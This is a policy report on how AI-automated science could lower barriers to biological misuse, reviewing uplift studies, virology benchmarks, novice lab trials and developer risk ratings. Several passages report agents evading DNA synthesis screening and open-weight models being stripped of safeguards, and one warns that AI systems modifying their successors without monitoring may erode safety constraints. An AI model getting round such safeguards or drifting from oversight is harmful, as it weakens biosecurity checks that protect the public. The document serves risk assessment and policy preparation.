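# Dual-use risks from AI-automated scientific research and how policymakers can prepare

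## What is AI-automated research, and how could it make misuse easier?

AI-automated research is scientific work in which artificial intelligence (AI) carries out tasks that researchers used to do themselves, such as searching the literature, proposing explanations, and choosing and running experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. A later robotic system, Adam, formed hypotheses about the genes of baker's yeast, ran experiments to test them and revised its conclusions. Adam could work on only one narrow subject, whereas systems of the 2020s are built on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can write code, operate other software and work in many fields.

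Much of the research that AI systems could speed up is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge, tools or materials can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, AI could lead to faster drug discovery and better cell therapies, but the same tools can reduce the expertise, time, cost and number of attempts needed to develop a biological weapon. How much they do so in practice depends on which parts of research AI can automate and what obstacles remain after that.

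### The stages of a research project

Suppose a detergent company wants an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) that removes stains in cold water. Its researchers read published research, form a hypothesis about which changes to a known enzyme would help, and design an experiment to test it. They obtain laboratory-made DNA that encodes the altered enzymes, microbes to produce them, chemicals and stained cloth. They run the experiment, analyse the results and usually start again with a better guess.

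An AI scientist is an AI system that carries out several of these stages. King does not use the term for software that does only one task well. For example, a program that predicts a protein's shape is valuable to scientists, but people still choose the question and decide what the answer means. In an automated laboratory, software and robots run the experiments with little human handling. Some automated laboratories are "self-driving," meaning the software uses each result to choose the next experiment. A cloud laboratory is one that customers use remotely.

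Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Its experiments run on computers, so it avoids most of the physical work that slows other sciences.

| Stage | AI scientist | Automated laboratory | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searches and summarises papers and data | No part | Searches papers, code and records of earlier tests |
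| Hypothesis | Proposes explanations or candidate designs | Little, beyond predicting which settings will work | Proposes changes to a model or to its training |
| Design | Plans the experiment and writes the protocol | Picks the next run within a fixed range, if self-driving | Writes the code and chooses the tests |
| Materials | Selects them, and can order them if people connect it to suppliers | Dispenses the stock that people load | Needs computing time and data |
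| Experiment | Runs simulations, but needs a laboratory for physical work | Runs the physical work | Trains and tests models on computers |
| Analysis | Interprets results and revises the hypothesis | Measures, records and updates its predictions | Compares scores and picks the next change |

Systems also differ in how much they decide for themselves. King's scale of autonomy runs from 0, an ordinary computing tool, to 5. At level 3, a system selects and runs experiments to answer a question that people have set. At level 4, it poses subsidiary questions of its own within a broad field, and at level 5 it would find important problems and pursue them without human involvement in the discovery. The scale measures only independence. A level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or mistaken work, so a high level doesn't reliably indicate danger.

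### Dual-use research and the trouble with lists

Biologists have argued about dual-use research for fifty years. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to work safely with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. In 2011 a dispute broke out over experiments on H5N1 bird flu and whether journals should publish them in full. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite both episodes as precedents for scientists restricting what they share when the danger to public health is severe. The US came to control such research partly through the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires anyone who works with a listed pathogen or toxin to register with the government and accept inspections. The programme has suspended or revoked the licences of at least ten institutions since the early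 2000s, according to *Catching bugs*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A separate US policy covers "dual-use research of concern", which is life-science research that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety on a broad scale.

Lists of dangerous organisms are better suited to controlling physical samples than to assessing AI models. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, point out that biologists now borrow parts of organisms to confer new traits, so an inspector learns less from the name of a whole organism than before. An AI model produces designs and advice, some of which could concern something that is on no list. Pannu and colleagues propose that evaluators ask what a model enables a person to do, such as make a pathogen spread more easily, whichever pathogen it is. They acknowledge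 that lists set clear boundaries that are easy to follow, and that they remain useful for controlling access to the organisms themselves. US policy had already moved in this direction by 2024, when it gave its closest attention to experiments that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential, whatever pathogen the researchers started from.

Uplift is how much a tool improves a person's chance of completing a task, compared with their chance without it. If 20 of every 100 novice bakers produce a good loaf with a cookbook, and 35 do so with a cookbook and an AI assistant, the assistant's uplift is 15 percentage points. A model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to anyone who owns the textbook, and Pannu and colleagues insist on measuring what a model adds to existing aids such as search engines. Uplift can also mean a decrease in the expertise, time or resources that a task requires,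 as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes it.

### Less skill, more attempts

Software for designing proteins is often free to download, but few people can use it well. The user has to choose the right program, prepare the input, type commands, write small scripts and interpret technical output. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes how an AI agent could do these things for the user. An agent is a language model that can plan, operate other software and carry out many steps by itself. With one, a detergent chemist who has never designed a protein might get a respectable list of candidate enzymes in an afternoon. The chemist would not need a specialist's help, even if the agent had added nothing to biological knowledge.

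What the chemist still lacks is the ability to make the enzyme. Much laboratory skill is "tacit", which is to say that nobody has written it down. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, separates three kinds:

- "Somatic" knowledge lives in the hands, like the muscle memory of using a pipette.
- "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a procedure that an experienced colleague could explain if asked.
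- "Communal" knowledge lies scattered among specialists in different fields.

An AI assistant with broad scientific knowledge can plausibly supply the adjustments and the cross-disciplinary knowledge. It helps little with manual laboratory skills, at least until robots can do that work. Past weapons efforts suggest that these obstacles were real. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to produce biological weapons although its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink thinks an AI assistant might have helped with some of the cult's difficulties, but acknowledges that the cult also failed for other reasons.

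A single weak step can limit a whole project. When every step has to succeed, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones worked. Raising one step's chance from 20 to 80 per cent makes the whole project four times as likely to succeed. But if the detergent chemist has a 1 per cent chance of managing the laboratory work, even excellent advice about design cannot raise the overall chance above 1 per cent. This is a reason to be cautious about tests that measure help with only one stage, and to watch for tools that improve the weakest step. The formula also leaves out how many people try. Sandbrink notes that if AI makes a difficult feat look achievable, more people may attempt it, and one of them may succeed.

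Automation also lets a single group make more attempts. If each altered enzyme has a 1 per cent chance of working, a researcher who tests ten has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and a robot that tests 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. A self-driving laboratory does better than that because it learns from its failures. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024) records a workshop at which the drug company Recursion described performing millions of experiments a week. Dual-use research has traditionally depended on trial and error, as Pannu and colleagues observe, so the ability to run more trials would matter to a malicious group as it does to a drug company.

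Laboratory testing has physical limits. Cells take time to grow, instruments have queues, and some materials are scarce. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect that as the cost of producing a hypothesis approaches zero, the bottleneck will move to testing, and AI-generated ideas may pile up untested. In drug development, the inflation-adjusted cost per approved medicine has roughly doubled every nine years despite better computational design. Clinical trials account for much of that, however, and someone who intends harm would not run them, so this precedent is only partly relevant to misuse. Simulations can rule out bad candidates before anyone tests them, but they are approximations and cannot replace experiments. An ill-intentioned group would also need access to a well-equipped laboratory, which most people don't have.

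### Discoveries that no expert has made

So far, AI has only helped people do what some experts can already do, but it might also find things that no expert knows. In 1986, the researcher Don Swanson noticed that one body of papers linked fish oil to blood viscosity, and that another linked blood viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No publication had connected fish oil with the syndrome. As King retells it, the hypothesis could be inferred from the existing literature, but nobody before Swanson had read widely enough to see it.

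AI systems can look for such connections across far more papers than a person could read. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, call this exploring the "adjacent possible", meaning the extensions and combinations that existing knowledge already permits but nobody has worked through. They believe that perhaps the overwhelming majority of research papers fall into this category. If they are right, a system would not need exceptional insight to get ahead of today's experts. This is a security concern because safeguards depend on what experts already know. Officials draw up lists of hazards based on threats that someone has already recognised, and companies check orders against those lists.

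Researchers still have to verify a candidate before it counts as a discovery. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap from US national laboratories, universities and companies, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) consider verification to be the harder part of the work now. They describe an autonomous laboratory that reported dozens of new compounds before a published correction withdrew the central claims of novelty. Biology also has a shortage of data. Researchers have collected vast numbers of genetic sequences and protein structures but have much less information about what they do in a living thing, and Pannu and colleagues identify this gap as a barrier to more capable biological models.

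These limits constrain some sciences much more than others. In mathematics and software, a computer can often check the result without anyone having to grow cells or buy supplies. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues give this as the reason the strongest claims of autonomous discovery have come from mathematics and computation. An automated discovery in cryptography could therefore go from idea to confirmed result without the obstacles that slow biologists.

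### One system from plan to experiment

According to King, AI scientists are distinctively dangerous because they join the stages of research. Technical knowledge alone is not new, but a system that also plans the work, buys the materials and controls the equipment is. Suppose the detergent company lets an agent run the enzyme project overnight. The agent reads the literature, designs fifty variants, orders the DNA, books time at a cloud laboratory, studies the results and places a second order before anyone arrives for work.

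In an ordinary company those steps would pass through a purchasing clerk, a supplier, a technician and a supervisor, any of whom might have asked what the order was for. These handovers work as security measures, although nobody designed them for that purpose. The need to involve many people has also held back secret programmes. According to Sandbrink, the difficulty of coordinating large teams under secrecy limited the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes. A small group that could do large-scale science without a large team would avoid some of that difficulty. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe how a person could design an experiment on a laptop in one jurisdiction and have robots carry it out in another, which also leaves it unclear whose rules apply.

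The joined-up system is also the furthest from existing practice. As of July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues knew of no verified case in which an AI agent had carried out the whole process of making a genuinely new discovery and confirming it by experiment. The systems that reasoned most independently relied on people to do the physical work, and those that completed the whole research cycle did so only on computers. Robotics and sample handling have advanced more slowly than the software that directs them, and agents are limited to what largely fixed equipment can do.

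Cloud laboratories add their own checks. At the National Academies workshop, D.J. Kleinbaum of Emerald Cloud Lab said the company vets users and experiments for biosecurity as well as for feasibility and safety. Customers must plan every step in advance and cannot tinker as they go, which Kleinbaum described as a major obstacle to adoption. The equipment also documents what it does, so anyone misusing it would leave a record. How reassuring these checks are depends on whether every supplier and laboratory is equally careful. Makers of synthetic DNA can check who is ordering and what the sequence could do, a practice known as synthesis screening, but the Belfer Center points out that US screening does not bind the whole private market.

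### Wider access and a higher ceiling

In 2023 it still made sense to sort the risks by type of software, as Sandbrink did in a scheme that many later writers adopted in some form. In this scheme, language models would give more people access to existing knowledge. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and propose new proteins or other biological agents, would raise the ceiling of harm by extending what skilled groups could do. Together, the two would put that higher ceiling within reach of more people. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts it consulted similarly distinguished risk from "diffusion" from risk from "amplification".

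The distinction between language models and biological design tools has blurred, because a language model acting as an agent can now operate a design tool. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models use protein-design software, suggests that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) can find the information, identify the right tool and run it. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, concluded more cautiously that agents can manage the initial interactions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

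The Frontier Model Forum warns that an AI agent might approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open software, or restore an ability that developers had deliberately filtered out. It might also help someone with no training assemble a new tool for a narrow purpose. The same agent would then be giving more people access to dangerous capabilities and helping to build tools that make greater harm possible. The Forum is particularly worried about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because users could alter them to get round their safeguards. It based its brief largely on conversations with experts and calls the findings preliminary, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than as evidence that all this happens today.

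Sandbrink's 2023 paper already anticipated that language models would offer a convenient way to operate design tools, and might eventually become better designers than the specialised software. The distinction between language models and design tools still has some use, because it directs attention to the obstacle that matters for a given person. A novice with an excellent design still has to make it. An expert group with a good laboratory is short of data and time for testing, so help with basic laboratory technique would be of no use to it.

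### When AI research speeds up AI itself

Automated AI research could affect every field at once because it produces better general-purpose models, whereas better protein software helps with research on proteins. For example, a change that lets a model keep track of longer documents helps historians, tax lawyers and chemists as soon as developers release it, even if no one designed it for chemistry.

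Automated AI research could make capabilities arrive sooner. If AI would otherwise have learned to design cold-water enzymes reliably in six years, and automated research cut that to two, there would be four fewer years to write rules for that ability. Warning time is the time between the first sign of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Preparation time is the time needed to put a safeguard or defence in place. Faster AI research could shorten warning time without shortening preparation time.

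Human oversight could also weaken. More machine-made research needs more expert reviewers, and reviewers who see a long run of sound results tend to stop checking carefully. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if AI systems modify themselves or their successors in a loop that nobody monitors, their behaviour may drift from what their developers intended, and safety constraints may erode. A model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests would be a hazard in every field where it is used. Tomašev and colleagues want AI research agents to work in closed environments, without open web access or the ability to acquire computing power. Jimenez and colleagues also call for monitoring of changes that AI systems make to AI systems.

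This mechanism is the most speculative of the set, and it depends heavily on how much of their research developers actually automate. A more capable model can't make yeast divide faster or find in existing papers a measurement that nobody has taken. It may plan better experiments and so need fewer of them, but a person or machine still has to run them. Automated AI research would therefore probably affect fields limited mainly by thinking and computing first, and fields that depend on slow, expensive lab work later. Defenders would get the better models too, and the balance between misuse and defense varies by field.

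### Accidents and laboratories at the margins

Specialists use "biosecurity" for measures against deliberate misuse and "biosafety" for the management of accidents, errors and other inadvertent harm. In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (August 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that assessments of AI and biology have concentrated on misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. Accidents are well documented in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI is enabling more people to attempt advanced biological work, and as that work spreads, more of it may take place in what Sudarshan and Hersman call the "gray zone": under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers who handle dangerous materials outside or at the margins of standard safety procedures, with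 intentions that are benign or at worst unclear.

As with repeated attempts, the chance of at least one serious accident rises with the number of laboratories. If each laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent across a hundred laboratories and about 63 per cent across a thousand. These figures are invented, and they assume that newcomers are as careful as established institutions, which is generous. A community workshop that uses an AI assistant to alter brewing yeast, for example, can get the procedure from the assistant, but not the experience a trainee gains from years of watching a senior colleague deal with spills. King makes a related point about automation in general, that a scientist who has never done an experiment by hand may be unable to tell why the automated version has failed.

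Governments would also find it hard to monitor some of these laboratories. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that US research oversight works mainly through federal funding, which leaves gaps in regulation and visibility where the money comes from elsewhere. Well-funded automated laboratories have hazards too. An AI error is more serious in a command to a robot than in a chatbot's answer, because it can damage equipment or create a danger. An intruder who broke into the controlling software could also quietly change a temperature or a concentration.

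Most laboratory accidents do little damage, as Sudarshan and Hersman acknowledge, and automation may even prevent some, since a robot follows its protocol exactly and logs what it did. Pannu and colleagues give priority to rare catastrophes. They want evaluators to begin with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, and they acknowledge that this departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which gives more attention to common and smaller risks. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Pannu and colleagues are deciding what to test in an AI model before its release, when effort is limited and the worst case matters most, while Sudarshan and Hersman are concerned with how laboratories operate from day to day. In laboratories, the same precaution often helps prevent both misuse and accidents. For example, a laboratory that tracks its dangerous materials and trains everyone who handles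 them is harder to steal from and less likely to have an accident.

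## What has been shown in biology and chemistry?

Researchers have tested what AI models know about biology, what they can do on a computer, and how much they help people in a laboratory. The best models now score almost three times as high as specialist virologists on written questions. The evidence that AI helps people in a laboratory is much weaker. The largest public trial with novices found no significant benefit from AI, although it used models from mid-2025. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless substitutes, which leave out some of what an attacker would have to do. There is far less public evidence about chemistry than about biology.

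### Knowledge tests

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. It covers practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment has failed. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. SecureBio reviewed and edited the questions, tested them on non-experts and kept 322, of which 221 include an image.

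Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1 per cent on average on questions from their own specialities. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 per cent and outperformed 94 per cent of the experts on questions in their own fields. The questions are meant to be hard to look up, and the usual format gives credit only for picking every correct statement from a list, so the experts' low score doesn't mean that virologists are usually wrong about their work.

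Scores rose quickly before then and have risen more slowly since. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and found that the top score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on the full VCT, about three points more than GPT-6 Astra, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The newer model did worse than earlier models on two other biology tests, and SecureBio describes the overall change as mixed, with no distinct step up in biological ability.

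The 61 per cent figure excludes questions that the model refused to answer, and it comes from a version with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. It therefore measures the model's knowledge, and an ordinary user would get less help. In a written test, an expert has also already noticed the problem, decided which details matter and described them in the right technical terms. A novice whose cells are dying may not notice, and may not know what to ask.

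### Biological work on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested whether novices could use the models' knowledge. Ten people from subjects such as English, philosophy and political science answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, attempted longer coding tasks, usually one each. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The data are reasonably compatible with a range of 2.6 to 6.9 times (the 95 per cent confidence interval).

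This is a large effect, but the novices still did worse than the models alone, partly because they asked poor questions or overruled good answers. Only ten people answered the written questions, so the result depends heavily on who happened to take part.

AI agents can do some of this work themselves, rather than helping a novice do it. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests them on tasks that require both biology and software skills, such as designing pieces of DNA and writing instructions for a laboratory robot, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the models do best on well-documented work that is mostly code, and are closer to ordinary expert level on tasks that need biological creativity. One of the tasks is to get past synthesis screening, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents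 beat the median expert at that too.

SecureBio also asked GPT-6.2 Astra to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them. A version without safeguards scored between 78 and 107 per cent across the tasks, and in some cases the rebuilt tool outperformed the published one. This gives some empirical support to the Frontier Model Forum's concern about restricted tools. If agents can rebuild tools reliably, withholding a tool while publishing a full account of how it works may not restrict access for long.

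### A laboratory trial with novices

Hands-on work is harder to study because it takes equipment, supervision and weeks of people's time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off.

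The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks included measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

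The trial's main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. The difference in growing cells was closest to significance, with success rates of 68.8 per cent with AI and 55.3 per cent without. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a statistically significant difference. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

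The AI group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This could matter outside a trial, where people can keep working past eight weeks. But getting further does not mean finishing the task, and the models may have been most useful for the easier early steps.

### What the missing effect means

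Chance could easily explain a result that isn't statistically significant, but such a result does not establish that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would complete the central tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

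The researchers combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced the chance of success, made no difference or helped considerably. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance.

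The trial is more informative about very large effects. If AI multiplied the chance of completing the central tasks by 2.62, the top of that interval, the success rate would rise from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent, and about five out of six novices would still fail. This is somewhat reassuring about a lone novice using a mid-2025 model, but less so about a large number of novices, because of the earlier point about repeated attempts.

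The trial was easier than reality in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and worked on separate tasks, some of them simplified, that they did not have to combine into one project. It was harder in other ways, because they could not ask another person for help or study the subject at home, and they had only eight weeks, while a determined person could take longer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models and specialised software make fewer errors.

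### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a demonstration than to learn from text. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and heavy users of the models were no more successful at growing cells than light users. Over the weeks, the AI group came to think less of the models' help, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

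*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. It found a problem other than the novices' possible lack of manual skill, which no chatbot could have given them. The analysis concentrated on assembling DNA. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. A model should be good at this, since it can be done entirely on a computer.

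Only 29 people in the AI group had both the right pieces and the right method on their last attempt, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. The original analysis put the success rate at 21 per cent, which suggested a lack of hands-on skill, because it included all 56 people who had asked for the correct materials. Many of those 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. The models had often given incorrect advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same consequential mistakes.

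The 41 per cent is probably too high for novices in general. People who chose the right pieces despite bad advice may have been more careful or more able than the rest, and so more likely to succeed in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues say nobody can know whether those who chose the wrong pieces would have failed anyway. Still, their analysis is a good reason to expect a larger effect if someone repeated the trial with current models.

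### Newer trials

In most of the trials that developers have published since then, participants write plans, which is quicker and safer than laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that the AI company Reflection ran before releasing its model Beam. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, without knowing which. Graders checked each plan for 14 elements that a successful plan would need.

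Because Reflection compared one model with another, the trial addresses whether releasing Beam would add to existing risk, but it cannot show how much either model improves on a search engine. Reflection reports that the study was small and its results were not statistically significant, and no one tested whether the plans would work. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

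People with more training may benefit more. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, reports a small planning trial with biologists who had doctorates. On a scale from 0 to 1, biologists with AI averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable. These biologists already know how to handle cells and equipment, so better planning might help them more than it would help a novice. There appears to be no published laboratory trial of AI help for experienced biologists, which is a serious gap.

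### Designing molecules and viruses

Other researchers have looked at whether AI can design something new that works. In 2022, scientists at the US company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had altered drug-discovery software to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and that it proposed about 40,000 candidates in under six hours. The scientists did not make any of the molecules, so the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect a design tool, but not whether the designs would work or how hard they would be to produce.

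Researchers have also used AI to design whole viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026) describes how a team at the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used a model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. The model generated complete new genomes using a known virus as a template. The team built the most promising of roughly 300 designs and put them into bacteria, and 16 produced working viruses. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

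Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, told 80,000 Hours that some of the designed viruses worked better than any natural ones of their type, and called the work a huge advance in a very narrow area. The area is narrow because these viruses have only 11 genes, biologists have studied them for decades, and the bacteria they infect are easy to grow. The model's developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. The experiment showed that AI can write a small working genome, but not that it can do the same for a virus that threatens people or give a virus a particular property on demand.

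Igiogbe also distinguishes between producing a design that works and understanding why. About 300 designs yielded 16 successes, which suggests that the team still depended on making and testing many of them. A success rate of 5 per cent may be enough for a group with a good laboratory, but it would be much more of a problem for a group that has to pay for every attempt and hide it.

AI agents have also made a discovery by searching existing data. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reported in September 2026 that about 950 agents, working mostly on their own, had searched an enormous DNA database and found a previously unknown enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Anthropic's experts don't yet know what the system does, and finding out will take laboratory work.

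### Choosing and running experiments

An AI scientist also has to decide what to try next, and the models are noticeably weaker at this. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. It gave the agents the records available at the time, asked for the next step, and graded their answers against the laboratory's actual decision. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

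Some answers may have deserved higher scores, because a laboratory's own decision is not always the only good one. The low scores also offer little reassurance because the agents often had the knowledge they needed but failed to use it, as Reilly and colleagues found by giving them one-sentence hints. A competent biologist working with an agent could supply such hints, and developers may be able to correct the weakness through training.

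*TwinLab-Bench (2026)* tested AI models in simulations of real laboratories, built mostly from real experimental data. The best model averaged less than 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running the test that would distinguish it from the alternatives. For example, suppose the detergent company's new enzyme removes more stains in cold water. The enzyme may be better, or the microbes may have produced more of it. A good scientist would measure the amount of enzyme before deciding which explanation is right.

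Physical experiments add a further difficulty. In June 2025 SecureBio connected OpenAI's o4-mini-high to a standard laboratory robot that moves small volumes of liquid, and the model wrote and ran a program that joined pieces of DNA. According to SecureBio, a human assistant gave the model the instructions for a commercial kit, told it where the materials were and supplied webcam photographs of the robot. The robot replaced much of the manual skill in this one procedure, but a person still had to obtain the kit and set up the equipment.

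Developers have begun to test more of this work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks because existing tests relied on tidy images chosen for scientific papers, whereas daily laboratory work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory project from the system card, in which the model had to modify three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results. A simulation can test whether a plan is coherent, but it can't show whether someone has contaminated the samples.

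*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. If professionals with well-equipped laboratories get limited help with experiments, amateurs are unlikely to get much more.

### How developers rate the risk

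EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both of its latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, "High" for biological and chemical capability and "Critical," the level above, for cybersecurity. A model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI first applied that rating in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, without definitive evidence that the model could give such help. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes the decision as precautionary.

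Anthropic and Google took similar positions in 2025. In May, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. That summer, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction, which is below the level Google considers dangerous in itself. The three companies use different thresholds, so readers can't rank the models by comparing the labels.

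The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reached a compatible conclusion. It found that general-purpose AI can provide detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, including expert-level laboratory instructions. It noted that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop such weapons. According to the report, it is also difficult to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and equipment, still hold people back.

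Much of this evidence comes from tests that the developers run themselves. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025 and found that each gave useful details that the others left out. To check a rating, an outsider needs to know what the questions were like, how hard the testers tried to get good answers from the model, and how well experts did on the same questions.

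Outside testing can also catch faults in safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external filters off, refused 2.1 per cent of requests in a test of evading synthesis screening, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals matter because someone may get around the filters, or OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users.

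### Is laboratory skill still the main obstacle?

Sceptics think that tests of knowledge miss the hardest part of the work. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and by failing repeatedly under supervision. A written procedure that works in one laboratory often needs adjusting in another, because water, equipment and materials differ. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* adds that any design, however good, needs repeated real-world testing, and that the process was complicated for earlier weapons programmes.

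Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the sceptics treat very different skills as if they were one. They and their co-authors, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, estimate how long each kind takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
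| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of a new kind of failure | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgment is a real obstacle, but they claim that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills, which many people have. US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition in engineering living things. The Belfer Center argues that language models can also replace some knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire, by reasoning through procedures and helping to troubleshoot them.

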